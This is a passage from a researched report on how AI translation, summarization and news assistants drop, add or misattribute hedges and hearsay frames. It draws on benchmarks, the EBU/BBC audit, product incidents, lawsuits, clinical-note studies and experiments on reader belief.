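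A translator can also add connotations that the original lacks. The German textbook lists "allegedly", "supposedly" and "reportedly" together as ways to render the subjunctive, but they aren't equivalent. "Reportedly" passes a claim on, "allegedly" suggests an accusation, and "supposedly" hints that the writer doesn't believe it. In another of the textbook's examples, the English version has a chancellor "claim" at a press conference that the Chinese premier will visit, though the German expresses no doubt. In Transblawg's *Indirect speech in judgments/Indirekte Rede in Urteilen DE>EN*, a legal translator similarly finds "allegedly" a bit negative for reported speech in a German court judgment.

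Conditionals complicate the German case further, because the second subjunctive, the Konjunktiv II, is the usual form for hypotheticals but also appears in reported speech. "Die Gase wären giftig" can mean that somebody says the gases are poisonous, or that they would be poisonous under some condition. Only the surrounding text can show which is meant, so a system that translates one sentence at a time may turn hearsay into a hypothesis. German also doesn't require a subjunctive in reported speech, so an ordinary *sind* ("are") may still be part of the journal's report.

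### When Turkish needs a choice that English didn't make

A translator working from English into Turkish has to add information. "Ahmet saw Ali" doesn't indicate how the writer knows, but the Turkish version needs a past-tense verb, normally with the suffix -mIş or -DI. Using -mIş adds distance that the English didn't have, while -DI may suggest that the writer was there, although linguists disagree about how strongly. Some consider -DI an ordinary past tense that listeners associate with witnessing only in certain contexts, which would make it a fairly harmless default.

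The suffix can also express trust in the source. Karakaş and Şimşek asked 75 native speakers to complete sentences such as "According to the municipality's SMS alert, the water ..." and "According to the lady next door, the water ...". Both sentences report second-hand information and name its source. Of the answers that used either suffix, 67.7% had -DI when the source was trustworthy and 51.8% when it was not. A translator of the English sentence about the neighbour must therefore choose a form that can suggest how far to believe her, which the English does not indicate.

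The researchers gave ten language models a larger set of 200 such sentences. The models completed them freely, completed them with an instruction to use the past tense, or chose between two given words. The table shows the percentage of -DI among usable answers for people and three of the models.

| Who answered, and how | Trusted source | Less trusted source |
|---|---|---|
| Turkish speakers, free completion | 67.7 | 51.8 |
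| Gemma 3 27B, free completion | 98.5 | 88.9 |
| Gemma 3 27B, choice of two words | 78.9 | 66.3 |
| Qwen3 32B, free completion | 94.7 | 89.0 |
| Qwen3 32B, choice of two words | 81.0 | 77.0 |
| WiroAI 8B, free completion | 91.5 | 95.2 |
| WiroAI 8B, choice of two words | 15.2 | 11.0 |

Gemma 3 moved in the same direction as the people, but from a much higher starting point. WiroAI's preference flipped when the question changed, which suggests that the municipality and the neighbour had little effect on it. The -DI word was always option A, so the choice task may partly have measured a bias toward one letter. Another model, from Trendyol, chose -mIş for all 200 sentences. Many of the free completions contained neither suffix, so only 64.5% of Gemma 3's and 16.8% of WiroAI's were usable.

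The test involved filling gaps rather than translating, and the models were open and of modest size. Still, a strong default towards -DI would matter in translation, because if a model drops "reportedly" from an English sentence and writes the verb with -DI, nothing in the Turkish marks the claim as hearsay.

### What translation tests have covered

There is little direct evidence on how current models translate evidentials and hedges. The closest large test, *Linguistically Motivated Evaluation of the 2023 State-of-the-art Machine Translation* (Manakhimova, Avramidis and colleagues, 2023), ran 13 systems on German sentences that each contained a particular grammatical feature. It used hand-written rules, backed by a human annotator, to check whether the English translations handled that feature correctly. The accuracies below are percentages.

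| Feature of the German sentence | Sentences | GPT-4 | Average of 13 systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect speech | 15 | 86.7 | 85.1 |
| Conditional | 16 | 100.0 | 99.5 |
| Modal verb, present tense | 109 | 100.0 | 91.2 |
| Modal verb, preterite subjunctive II (such as *könnte*, "could") | 78 | 73.1 | 85.0 |
| Modal verb, future subjunctive II ("would be able to") | 59 | 64.4 | 82.0 |

The systems made almost no errors on ordinary conditionals, presumably because German and English both use an "if" clause. They did less well on indirect speech, but GPT-4's 86.7% is 13 sentences out of 15, so one sentence changes the score by nearly seven points. The low scores on subjunctive modals are more worrying because these verbs often express possibility. However, a translation could keep the possibility and still fail by getting the tense wrong, and the accuracy figure doesn't separate tense errors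 from lost possibility. The test also consisted mostly of single sentences, which leaves out the hardest German case, where the reporting verb is a sentence or more away.

The same research group tested newer systems, including Gemini, Claude-4 and GPT-4.1, on translation from English into Russian. *Fine-Grained Evaluation of English-Russian MT in 2025* (Manakhimova, Kulinovskaya and colleagues, 2025) used 465 test items in 13 categories, but the categories it describes don't include hearsay or hedging. It found that the best systems now translate less literally and are better at leaving out redundant words. This makes the Russian more natural, but it could also lead systems to drop hedges, which are easy to mistake for redundant words. A test with no category for hedges wouldn't be designed to catch this.

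Automatic scores may also miss a possibility translated as a certainty. *ACES* (2022), a set of examples for testing programs that score translations, includes a German sentence with *könnte* ("could") about a freedom that could end under a new regulation. The correct translation differs from the incorrect one only in having "could end" instead of "will end". The human reference translation has "might end". A score that counts words shared with the reference would rate both translations equally, since neither "could" nor "will" appears in the reference.

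### Chains of translations

Repeated translation, like repeated paraphrasing within English, gives a model many chances to lose a frame. Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, had models translate English texts of 100 to 200 words into another language and back 100 times. They used 150 texts from each of three collections (news, book summaries and film scripts). They mainly tested two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. The intermediate languages were French, German, Dutch, Vietnamese, Chinese and Thai.

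The texts drifted furthest through Thai. For news translated by Llama, the factual score fell about four and a half times as steeply through Thai as through French. Longer routes were worse. When each round passed through French, Thai, Chinese and German, with the two models taking turns at random, the factual score fell to 0.054 by the tenth round. By the hundredth round of one chain, a story about a lorry driver fined for dropping slabs on the road had become one about $50,000 in compensation for a small car hit by a rock.

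Mohamed and colleagues scored how much wording and meaning each version shared with the original, and had a model check each version's individual statements against the original text. They did not measure whether frames were kept. Even if the checker counted a dropped "allegedly" as an error, the total would not show how many errors were of that kind. The lorry example doesn't help, because every version of it reports an event as plain fact.

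Factual drift isn't a reliable proxy for frame loss. Mohamed and colleagues found that facts survived better at a low temperature, a setting that makes a model favor its most likely words. But when Belem and colleagues made models always choose the most likely word in English rewriting, certainty distortion increased. The two results don't conflict, because the models and tasks differ, but a setting that preserves facts may not preserve hedges. Mohamed and colleagues have released their data, so anyone could rescore the news chains for attributions and modal verbs.

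### What a better test would need

A good test would use pairs of source sentences that differ only in the marker. The German example makes such a pair if *seien* alternates with *sind* after the same opening sentence about the journal. These are the possible outcomes:

| German verb | English translation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *seien* (reported) | According to the report, the gases are poisonous. | Frame kept |
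| *seien* (reported) | The gases are poisonous. | Frame lost |
| *sind* (stated as fact) | The gases are poisonous. | Frame kept |
| *sind* (stated as fact) | According to the report, the gases are poisonous. | Frame added |

A system that never adds an attribution gets half of these sentences right, and so does one that always adds one. Scoring by pairs removes that advantage, because a system earns a point only when it translates both sentences in a pair correctly. Both systems then score zero, and random guessing scores about 25%. Evaluators should still count lost and added frames separately.

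The raters have to be bilingual, because someone who reads only the English sees nothing wrong with "The gases are poisonous". Tosun, in *Machine translation*, came close to the right design by showing 36 Turkish–English bilinguals machine translations of simple sentences that differed in evidential meaning. But the study measured how well people notice errors and which translations they prefer, not how often a system makes errors. *Machine translation* also reports an interaction between translation direction, information source and the age at which participants acquired the language. Scores may therefore depend on who the raters are, so a test should include both early and late bilinguals.

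Translation into Turkish needs a different scoring rule, because there is often no single correct suffix. Even for the less trusted sources, about half of the native speakers' usable answers had -DI. A fair test would compare the model's choices with the spread of choices bilingual people make when translating the same sentences. In *Lost in translation, apparently*, Tosun and Filipović (2022) already used a Turkish–English translation task to study how bilinguals process evidentials. Scorers would also have to look beyond the verb, since a Turkish sentence with -DI still keeps the frame if it names the neighbour as the source.

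## Errors found in news assistants, phone alerts, search summaries and clinical notes

In the experiments described so far, researchers chose the texts and the instructions. In ordinary use, people ask their own questions and the product finds its own sources, so a frame can be lost at more points. A search may return a satirical column without its heading, or an answer may merge three articles without showing who said what. The errors found in these products include both lost frames and plain inventions, which have to be separated case by case.

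### The broadcasters' audit

The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, published one of the largest audits of AI assistants' news answers, *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, in 2025. In May and June that year, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries questioned the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages. All the broadcasters asked the same 30 core questions, which were based on real searches and included "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?" Some added local questions. In total, 271 journalists rated 3,062 answers without knowing which assistant had produced them.

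The journalists rated each answer on several criteria as having no issues, some issues or significant issues. A significant inaccuracy, for example, was one that could materially mislead a reader. The figures below cover the 2,709 answers to core questions.

| Criterion | Significant issues (%) | Range across broadcasters (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Any criterion | 45 | 26–67 |
| Sourcing | 31 | 14–51 |
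| Accuracy, including quotes | 20 | 8–40 |
| Context | 14 | 4–24 |
| Direct quotes, where the answer had any | 12 | 2–25 |
| Opinion presented as fact | 6 | 1–17 |
| Editorializing, where the answer used the broadcaster's content | 6 | 2–15 |

Sourcing problems contribute most to the headline figure of 45%, so it is not a rate of frame loss. An answer could fail on sourcing because it had no links, or because the linked page didn't contain the claim, even if every "alleges" was in place. Gemini also raises the total a good deal, with significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, compared with about 18% for the other three assistants combined.

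The criterion closest to frame loss was whether an answer distinguished opinion from fact and credited opinions to the right people. The 6% counts only answers with significant issues. Adding those with "some issues", whose number is in the report's appendix, brings the share to 24% (650 of 2,709). Neither figure measures frame loss exactly, because both include opinions credited to the wrong person and leave out forecasts and conditions. Their denominator also includes answers to questions that involve hardly any opinion, such as how many countries will host the World Cup.

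Results also varied widely between broadcasters. Each rated roughly 120 core answers, so 1% is about one answer and 17% about twenty. The language, the available sources and the strictness of the journalists could all contribute, and the EBU warns that the study wasn't designed to separate them. Project teams rechecked every significant issue that a journalist had reported, which removes false alarms but does less to find errors that a journalist missed.

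The BBC had run a similar test on its own content in December 2024. Between the two rounds, the share of answers with any significant issue fell from 51% to 37%, and the share with significant problems separating opinion from fact fell from 12% to 3%, or about seven of 237 answers. The later round had fewer questions about fast-moving stories, which are harder for assistants, and this may explain part of the improvement.

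There is no sign of a later international round. The EBU (2025) was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis when it published the results. In July 2026 it was still citing the October 2025 figures at a United Nations event, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). Newer models have replaced the ones the EBU tested.

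### Claims that lost their speaker

The audit's examples show more about frames than its percentages do. When Czech Radio asked what NATO does, Copilot stated as fact that membership "provides the best security guarantees in modern history", a claim from an interview with the politician Alexandr Vondra. When Radio-Canada asked about the tariffs, Copilot presented the White House's account of the calculation as undisputed, although several economists had disputed it. In both cases the words could be traced to a source, and Copilot omitted only the speaker.

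Other answers attributed claims to the wrong source. Gemini wrote that "critics, including SVT and other news sources" accused Viktor Orbán of undermining Hungary's institutions, which presented SVT, Sweden's public broadcaster, as a party to the dispute it was covering. Copilot credited the German broadcaster ZDF with a finding about climate change and forest fires that came from an Imperial College London researcher ZDF had quoted.

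The wording of the audit's questions may have encouraged some of these errors. Each question began with an instruction such as "Use SVT sources where possible", and the EBU suggests that Gemini may have complied only by adding "according to" and the broadcaster's name. Journalists found sourcing claims that were wrong or impossible to verify in 54% of Gemini's answers, and in no more than 4% of any other assistant's. People who don't name a broadcaster in their questions might see fewer of these errors.

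Quotation marks are a frame too, because readers take the words inside them to be exactly what somebody said. In a BBC story about a strike by refuse workers, a union leader said her members "can't afford to have savage pay cuts". Perplexity quoted her as saying that they "cannot withstand drastic pay reductions", which would have been a fair paraphrase without the quotation marks. Professional editors have let the same error through. According to Tobitt (2026), in *AI in journalism*, the *New York Times* printed an AI-generated summary of the views of Pierre Poilievre, the Canadian opposition leader, as a direct quote.

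Assistants have also misrepresented forecasts. After the 2025 Myanmar earthquake, the United States Geological Survey's model gave a 35% probability that between 10,000 and 100,000 people had died. Perplexity gave the range to the Italian broadcaster Rai and said officials had not confirmed the figures. That wording still conveys some doubt, but it suggests that somebody had counted bodies and was waiting for official confirmation, when the range was a model's estimate.

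The report discusses over-confidence at length but gives no score for it. The assistants refused only 17 of 3,113 questions. One BBC journalist complained that Gemini filled a gap with explanation where a good reporter would have written "we don't know". Much of this concerns calibration, because the assistant is overstating its own knowledge rather than a source's. Over-confidence can also hide the fact that a claim is rumour. Perplexity named five of Vladimir Putin's children in an answer to the Canadian broadcaster CBC without giving a source, though most of what circulates about his family is rumour.

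Editorializing differs from losing a frame because the assistant attributes to a source an opinion the source never expressed. ChatGPT described Donald Trump's way of setting tariffs as "simplistic, even flawed" and cited the Belgian broadcaster RTBF, which had used neither word.

The audit had no criterion for frame addition, but it did find cases of it. Two American astronauts had spent nine months on the International Space Station, instead of the planned eight days, after their spacecraft malfunctioned. When asked in Finnish why astronauts had been stuck in space, Gemini replied that they hadn't been, and that the user might be thinking of a science-fiction film. It gave a very similar answer in Portuguese. In May 2025, Gemini's answer to Radio France described Trump's second term as a possibility, although the White House page it cited had the correct information. The audit's totals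 probably counted these errors, which presented reported facts as fiction or speculation, under accuracy.

Perplexity also treated missing coverage as a denial. It found nothing about Elon Musk and a Nazi salute on the website of Georgia's public broadcaster, which had taken no position, but its answer stated that, according to the broadcaster, Musk "did not use the Nazi salute".

### Apple's notification summaries

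In late 2024 Apple introduced a feature that condensed several phone notifications from an app into a line or two, which left little room for detail. Each summary appeared beside the app's logo, so readers could easily think the publisher had written it.

In December 2024, an alert generated by Apple's AI news feature under the BBC's logo falsely reported that Luigi Mangione, the man accused of killing the chief executive of UnitedHealthcare, had shot himself. *Apple suspends AI news after BBC complaints* (Advanced Television, 2025) describes other false alerts, which reported that Luke Littler had won the world darts final, which had not yet taken place, and that the tennis player Rafael Nadal had come out as gay. The same feature reduced a *New York Times* headline about an International Criminal Court arrest warrant to "Netanyahu arrested" (Willison, 2024).

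Only the Netanyahu alert clearly lost a frame. A warrant orders an arrest that may never happen, but the alert reported the arrest as done. The Mangione alert invented the claim that he had shot himself, since he hadn't and nobody had alleged it. The Littler alert reported a future result as past, but the model more likely confused two matches than lost a frame, since the BBC's story was about his semi-final win. The Nadal alert was based on a story about another player.

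The BBC complained in December. Apple did not reply until January, when it promised to make clearer that AI had written the summaries. Critics thought this was far too little. According to the BBC's *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts*, the company then switched the feature off for news and entertainment apps and italicized the summaries for other apps.

Apple brought the news summaries back in July 2025 in a test version of iOS 26, its phone software. MacRumors' *iOS 26 Beta 4 Reintroduces Notification Summaries for News Apps* (2025) reports that users could accept or decline them by category, and that each one appeared in italics, labelled as produced by Apple's AI. Apple said it had fixed problems that could cause confusion with headlines. The set-up screen also carried a red warning that summarization "may change the meaning of original headlines", according to 9to5Mac's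 *iOS 26 beta 4 re-enables Apple Intelligence notification summaries for news apps*. The public release of iOS 26 included the feature.

The label and the warning tell readers that a machine condensed the summary, but they don't give any statement back the context it had in the article. "Netanyahu arrested" in italics still means he was arrested, and a reader who has to open the article to find out about the warrant has gained little from the summary. Apple hasn't published an error rate from before or after the change, so outsiders can't tell how much the model itself improved.

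### Satire and invented companies in search answers

Systems that write search summaries have to recognize jokes, and the only sign that a text is a joke may be where it was published. In May 2024, soon after Google introduced AI Overviews at the top of its search results, one of these summaries advised people to eat at least one small rock a day. The advice came from *The Onion*, a satirical newspaper. Liz Reid, then Google's head of search, explained that a geological software company had republished the article on its website. The model therefore received the text without some of the context that showed it was satire.

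April Fools' stories rely on their date to show that they are jokes, and that signal is lost once the day has passed. In 2020 the Welsh journalist Ben Black published a spoof story about the town of Cwmbran holding a world record for its density of roundabouts. In 2025 he found Google's AI presenting the record as real.

The broadcasters' audit includes two cases from Radio France. When asked why people hate Tesla, Perplexity drew on a humorous column and stated that arriving at a left-wing family dinner in one of the cars "can now provoke hostile reactions". The answer did not mark this as comic exaggeration. When asked about Musk's alleged salute, Gemini relied on a satirical radio segment. It named the segment and wrote "allegedly", but still presented a comedian's material as testimony.

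Some invented material isn't labeled as invented. In 2026, a ProPublica reporter investigating a Texas businessman found a website for one of his companies that described more than 850 employees and storage sites around the world. The phone numbers were dead, there was no trace of the executives online, and the page's code included a line about requesting a missing feature "in your next prompt". The company is legally registered, but everything on its website appears to be fictional. ProPublica's *How Google And AI Nearly Made A Seasoned Reporter Spiral* (2026) reports that Google's AI Overview described the business as genuine and listed it among the "notable recipients" of an industry award.

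The website was presented as fact, so a summary of it had no fictional frame to lose, but the overview could have kept the attribution. "The company says on its website that it won the award" would have been true, and the reporter would have known where to start checking.

None of these cases involves a drill or a simulation reported as a real event. This is only weak evidence that such errors are rare, because the core questions in the broadcasters' audit were about news stories, and a mistake about an exercise log would usually stay inside the organization that held the exercise.

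### Chatbots and search summaries on state propaganda

NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) is more recent and more favourable to chatbots. NPR, the American public radio network, and NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, chose 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025. They wrote two questions about each story, one neutral ("did this happen?") and one that assumed the story was true.

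The second kind presupposes a claim, as in "Why did Ukraine bomb the monastery?" In fact, Russia had shelled the building. All six chatbots and Google's AI Overview rejected the premise.

NPR counted an answer as a debunk only if it challenged the claim at the start, analysed the claim or its sources accurately, and reached the right conclusion. It rated an answer that did none of these a complete failure, and anything in between "muddled". In mid-July 2026, the chatbots debunked the stories about three quarters of the time on average. Search summaries from Google, Bing and DuckDuckGo debunked them less often, though still in a majority of cases overall. Google's summaries did so most of the time, while Bing's usually did not.

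NPR also compared both with ordinary search links, counting a page of results as a failure only when every relevant link repeated the falsehood uncritically. This rule is generous to search because one sound link is enough to pass, even if the user clicks on another. The chatbots still had complete failures less often than the links did, while the summaries had them more often.

The products can be compared only roughly, because Google showed a summary for 27 of the 30 questions and Bing for fewer than half. Bing's result therefore rests on fewer than 15 answers to a different set of questions. Google objected that the queries were rare and that many of the "failed" answers gave useful context and links. The objection has some force for everyday use, but it is a weaker defence of an answer that repeats a false story, since the people who search for such stories are the ones who have come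 across them.

This test measures factuality, so it isn't a measure of frame loss either. An answer that said only "Russian media claim that Ukraine shelled the monastery" would report the claim's status faithfully, but it wouldn't count as a debunk because it doesn't challenge the claim. Most people want factuality when they ask whether something happened, but a request to summarize a Russian article would call for a different standard.

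Two answers do concern frames. Asked how many people had signed a petition against Taiwan's president, ChatGPT wrote that the reported numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media and affiliated accounts. Adding a claim's origin is useful when the question is about the world. Meta AI told users that a story about Ukrainian soldiers staying illegally in France came from the magazine *Le Point*. The magazine had published no such story, and Meta AI had repeated the false attribution from a video impersonating it.

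Meta AI said it could find no official confirmation, but only in the sixth paragraph and again at the end. NPR treated such answers as muddled. A late caveat is better than none, but anyone who stops reading early will miss it.

Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking organization, got worse results in the same month when it asked several models about fake content and false claims circulating online. Multiple models repeated misinformation, in some cases even after Full Fact had published articles on the subject. Models can have a good average over 15 stories and still fail in many individual cases.

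### Accusations in court

Two American lawsuits over accusations in AI-written text are mainly about invention. In 2023 a journalist asked ChatGPT to summarize a complaint that a gun-rights group had filed against officials in Washington State. In ChatGPT's summary, the complaint accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling money from the group. The real complaint didn't mention Walters. The summary correctly presented the embezzlement as an accusation, as a summary of a legal complaint should, but ChatGPT had invented the accusation.

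Walters sued OpenAI for defamation in Georgia and lost in May 2025. The court cited, among other reasons, ChatGPT's warnings that it could be wrong and the journalist's disbelief in the output. By that reasoning, a general disclaimer affects how a reasonable reader should take every sentence beneath it. The journalist also had the real complaint to check the output against, whereas most readers of a search summary don't have the source document.

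In 2025 Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, sued Google over a statement in an AI Overview that the state's attorney general was suing the company for deceptive sales practices. The attorney general had sued other solar companies, but not Wolf River. Wolf River says customers cancelled contracts as a result of the statement. A federal judge sent the case back to the state courts, and by the end of 2025 no court had decided whether Google was liable.

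The Google case is closer to an error of attachment than to pure invention, because a real lawsuit seems to have been linked to the wrong defendant. The allegation was again presented as an allegation. "The attorney general is suing the company" doesn't assert that the company deceived anyone, but it could still drive customers away. Keeping the word "alleges" therefore doesn't protect someone nobody has accused. A summary stating that a defendant had committed a crime that prosecutors had only alleged would be a frame loss with no invention, and neither case tests how a court would treat that.

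### Notes of medical consultations

Models now draft clinical notes from recordings of conversations between doctors and patients. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs ...* (2025), Asgari and colleagues had clinicians compare 12,999 sentences from such notes with the transcripts. They found unsupported statements in 191 sentences (1.47%) and judged 44% of these errors to be major, meaning they could affect the patient's diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected.

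The clinicians sorted the unsupported statements into four types:

| Type of error | Share of the 191 (%) | What the note did |
|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | 43 | Stated something that was not in the conversation |
| Negation | 30 | Reversed a clinically relevant fact |
| Context | 17 | Mixed up topics that were unrelated in the conversation |
| Causality | 10 | Gave a cause that the conversation did not support |

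The study calls all four types hallucinations, but they are not equally relevant to lost frames. A fabricated examination has no frame to lose because the source never mentioned it. A reversed negation, such as "has chest pain" for a patient who denied it, changes the statement but not its certainty. Errors of context and causality are more likely to include lost frames, for instance when a doctor's guess about a cause is recorded as the cause. The scheme has no class for a "possible" diagnosis that becomes definite, although the 2010 i2b2 competition had separate labels for possible and conditional problems. The experiments on rewriting X-ray sentences give better evidence about that error.

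These rates are per sentence, so the share of notes containing an error is probably higher. Reversed facts made up about 0.44% of sentences. If they were spread evenly, about one note in eight would contain one, assuming 30 sentences to a note. The clinicians also found that the notes wrongly omitted 3.45% of the sentences in the transcripts. Leaving out "only if the pain gets worse", for example, could turn a conditional instruction into an unconditional one.

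The figures come from a development experiment, not from notes in patients' files. They are averages across 18 versions of the prompts and workflow, some much better than others. Several of the researchers worked for Tortus, a company that makes note-writing software. In a clinic, a doctor is supposed to read the draft before signing it, which should catch some of the errors, though how many depends on how closely a busy doctor reads.

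### From cases to rates

Audits and incidents show that models drop, swap and add frames in products people use. They can't show how often, partly because some errors are more likely to be noticed and reported than others. The BBC saw its logo above a false headline about a famous defendant and could complain, but a patient whose note has lost a "possibly" may never see the note. Publishers and defendants also have good reason to report a claim that has become too strong, while hardly anyone would complain about an unnecessary "reportedly", so collections of incidents will tend to miss added frames.

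The audits, by contrast, have a known number of answers, but their questions aren't a sample of what people ask. The broadcasters told the assistants which sources to prefer, while NPR chose stories designed to deceive. Errors are also hard to recheck because companies change their products after publication. When NPR showed Microsoft the queries on which Bing had failed, Bing stopped producing summaries for them.

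Estimating how often these errors occur would require a random sample of real summaries, the texts they were based on, and raters who looked for added frames as well as lost ones. The companies that run the assistants hold the summaries and source texts. An error rate still wouldn't show who reads the summaries or what they come to believe, which would require experiments on readers.

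## What readers believe after a summary

Losing a frame matters most if readers would have believed the claim less with the frame. An experimenter could test this with three groups of readers. The first reads nothing about the port's operator, the second reads "The inspector alleges that the operator skipped two checks", and the third reads "The operator skipped two checks". The difference in belief between the second and third groups is the effect of losing the frame, and the difference between the first and second is how much the claim raises belief even with the frame.

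Experiments on AI-written summaries have mostly tested whether people pick up wrong details, not whether they mistake fiction or hypotheticals for fact. Older psychology experiments are more relevant because they compared accusations with questions and denials, and tested what people learn from stories they know are invented.

### Headlines that only ask or deny

In *Incrimination Through Innuendo*, Wegner, Wenzlaff and colleagues (1981) had people read a headline about a stranger and rate their impression of him. Some read an accusation, "Bob Talbert Linked with Mafia". Others read the same claim as a question or a denial ("Bob Talbert Not Linked with Mafia"), and a comparison group read something neutral, such as that the person had arrived in the city. The question left nearly as bad an impression as the accusation. The denial left a less negative impression, but still a worse one than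 the neutral headline.

In a second experiment, the researchers attributed the headlines either to respected newspapers or to tabloids. The accusation had less effect when it came from a tabloid, but the source made less difference when the headline was a question. Perhaps readers consider whether a newspaper is trustworthy when it asserts something, but not when it only asks.

This is almost the three-group design, but the ratings measured what people thought of the man, not whether they believed he had links to the Mafia. A reader could think worse of him and still remember that the newspaper had only asked whether he had such links.

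One explanation, from *Where Leading Questions Can Lead* (Swann, Giuliano and Wegner, 1982), is that observers know the rules of conversation, so they infer that somebody who asks a leading question has some basis for it and treat the question as evidence for what it implies. This is often sensible. For example, a newspaper seldom denies that a man belongs to the Mafia unless somebody has suggested it, and an inspector's allegation is some reason to think the operator skipped the checks. A reader who becomes more suspicious after an accurate summary hasn't necessarily made a mistake, so the gap between the first and second groups shouldn't always be zero.

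A question can also plant a claim that it doesn't ask about. *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (2024) builds on a classic experiment by Elizabeth Loftus and John Palmer, in which people watched a video of a car accident and then estimated the speed. Their estimates differed markedly depending on the verb used in the question, such as "hit", "bumped" or "contacted". In the newer study, people watched footage of an armed robbery, and some then answered misleading questions, including whether there had been a security camera near where the robbers parked the car.

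MIT Media Lab's *AI Doesn't Just Lie* reports that about a third of the people who were asked misleading questions about a robbery later recalled seeing the robbers arrive in a car, although there was no car. The false memory was still there a week later. The question that mentioned the car was about a camera, but it presupposed the car, just as saying that the inspector knows checks were skipped presupposes that they were. A summary that kept the question as a question would therefore still pass on the false idea that there was a car.

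### False facts in stories

Fiction is a stronger test than a headline, because readers know from the start that the story is made up. Marsh, Meade and Roediger (2003), in *Learning Facts from Fiction*, had people read short stories containing claims about the real world, some of them false, and then take a general knowledge test. People who had read a false claim were more likely to give it as an answer, even though they were aware of using the stories. Reading a false claim also made them more likely to think they had known it before the experiment.

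In *Learning Errors from Fiction* (2006), Marsh and Fazio warned some readers that the stories might contain errors, but those readers relied on the errors just as much as unwarned readers did. Simpler stories, which should have left readers more attention for checking, didn't help either. Asking readers to press a key whenever they noticed an error reduced the effect but didn't eliminate it. People can evidently check fiction against what they know, but they don't do it unless something keeps reminding them.

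The influence of a story may also grow with time. Appel and Richter (2007), in *Persuasive Effects of Fictional Narratives Increase over Time*, found that false claims in a story affected readers' beliefs more two weeks after reading than immediately afterwards. A common explanation is that people forget where they read something sooner than they forget what they read. The experiment had only 81 participants, but if the explanation is right, a summary that correctly labels every claim as fiction, hypothetical or reported fact could still mislead its readers two weeks later.

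These readers accepted background facts from fiction, but none came to believe that the characters existed, so their error differs somewhat from reporting a novel as news. Accepting such facts is normally reasonable, since novelists usually get capital cities right. In the case of the port, a reader of the novel probably wouldn't believe that the lower town had flooded, but might believe what a character says about how floodgates fail. Writing "in the novel" in a summary guards mainly against the belief that the town flooded.

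### Hedged, plain and emphatic answers

Hedges are the frame that language models handle most often in the rewriting experiments, and a recent experiment examined how they affect readers. For *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) recruited 304 American adults. Each judged 24 statements, half of them factual claims and half opinions from an online debating forum. Participants used a slider from 0 to 100 to rate how likely each claim was to be true, or how far they agreed with each opinion. They then read an AI-written answer and rated the statement again.

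The researchers had a model write each answer in three tones (hedged, plain and emphatic) without changing its content. The table shows how far people moved towards the AI's position on average, and how much they thought it had influenced them.

| Tone | Typical wording | Movement towards the AI (points) | Self-rated influence (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged | "I'm not sure", "might" | 10.6 | 56.7 |
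| Plain | Neither hedges nor emphasis | 15.6 | 63.1 |
| Emphatic | "Undoubtedly", "I am confident" | 13.2 | 61.9 |

Removing the hedge added 5 points, and adding emphasis brought no further gain. Plain answers also made people change sides more often than hedged answers did, but emphatic answers did not do so significantly more often than hedged ones. If this carries over to summaries, changing "may cause" to "causes" does more harm than changing "causes" to "undoubtedly causes", although readers would probably notice the second change more.

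The hedged answers still moved people by 10.6 points, about two thirds as far as the plain ones. This is the best available estimate of both gaps in the three-group design. A summary that drops the hedge makes readers more certain, but readers who see the hedge can still believe most of what they would have believed without it. Preserving the frame may therefore be necessary but not enough.

The same result also shows a drawback of adding a frame. In the factual half of the experiment, the AI's answer was always correct, though participants didn't know this. A hedge there cast unnecessary doubt on a true statement and probably kept some people from correcting their mistakes. Across both halves, people moved away from the AI's position in 22.7% of trials after a hedged answer, compared with 17.6% after a plain one. Over a third of these moves came from people who had misread which side the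 AI was on, but the tone of the answer made no significant difference to how often people misread it.

The study's design limits what it can show about summaries. The hedges expressed the AI's doubt about its own answer, whereas in "The researchers think the drug may help", the doubt belongs to the researchers, and a reader might even take it as a sign of careful work. Participants could not leave the slider at 50, so they had no way to answer "I don't know", which is often the right response to an allegation. 94% of them reported at least moderate trust in AI, so more suspicious readers might react differently. But participants changed their answers more when their first opinion was weak. Somebody reading a news summary about an unfamiliar company has hardly any opinion to begin with, so the effect on them could be larger than the study's averages.

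Belem and colleagues cite this experiment and a second paper as evidence that more confident model output changes beliefs more. The experiment's results support that for plain answers compared with hedged ones, but not for emphatic answers compared with plain ones. The second paper, *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* (Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt, 2026), is conceptual and has no experiment of its own on the question. It quotes Wu and colleagues in support, so the two citations are not independent evidence.

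The paper defines a person as offloading a belief onto an AI system when the system's output helps cause the belief, the person acts on it, and it continues to guide what they think and do. In one example, a newcomer to Cambridge asks a model where to buy groceries, goes to the expensive shop it suggests, and in time becomes a regular customer whom others see as posh. Guingrich and colleagues point out that people can depend on a system in this way while feeling that they made up their own minds. If a summary drops the frame around a claim, the resulting belief could outlast any memory of the summary. Testing whether this happens often would require an experiment that follows people over months.

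### Statements with no frame to notice

A summary can mislead readers even when it repeats the source's words exactly. Scientists often write generics such as "statins reduce cardiovascular events". *Generics in science communication* compared how laypeople, scientists and two models, ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek, interpret such sentences. Laypeople rated them as more credible and more widely applicable than most scientists did, and the models rated them higher still.

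A scientist who writes "statins reduce cardiovascular events" for colleagues can rely on them to fill in the unstated limits of the claim. Lay readers are less likely to fill them in, so a summary for the public can keep the scientist's wording and still leave its readers with a broader belief than the scientist's. Models also tend to remove limits when they summarize research, which turns careful sentences into ones that laypeople overgeneralize. The two effects could add up, although nobody in this comparison read a model's summary and the original side by side.

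The study measured how people rate sentences, not what they would do after reading one. It also doesn't show that the scientists' reading is always right, since some general claims do hold for nearly everyone and a cautious specialist may underrate them. But if readers are to understand what the researchers meant, "in this trial, statins reduced cardiovascular events among patients with high cholesterol" is safer for the public than the short version, even where a specialist would find it long-winded.

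### Wrong details and warnings about AI

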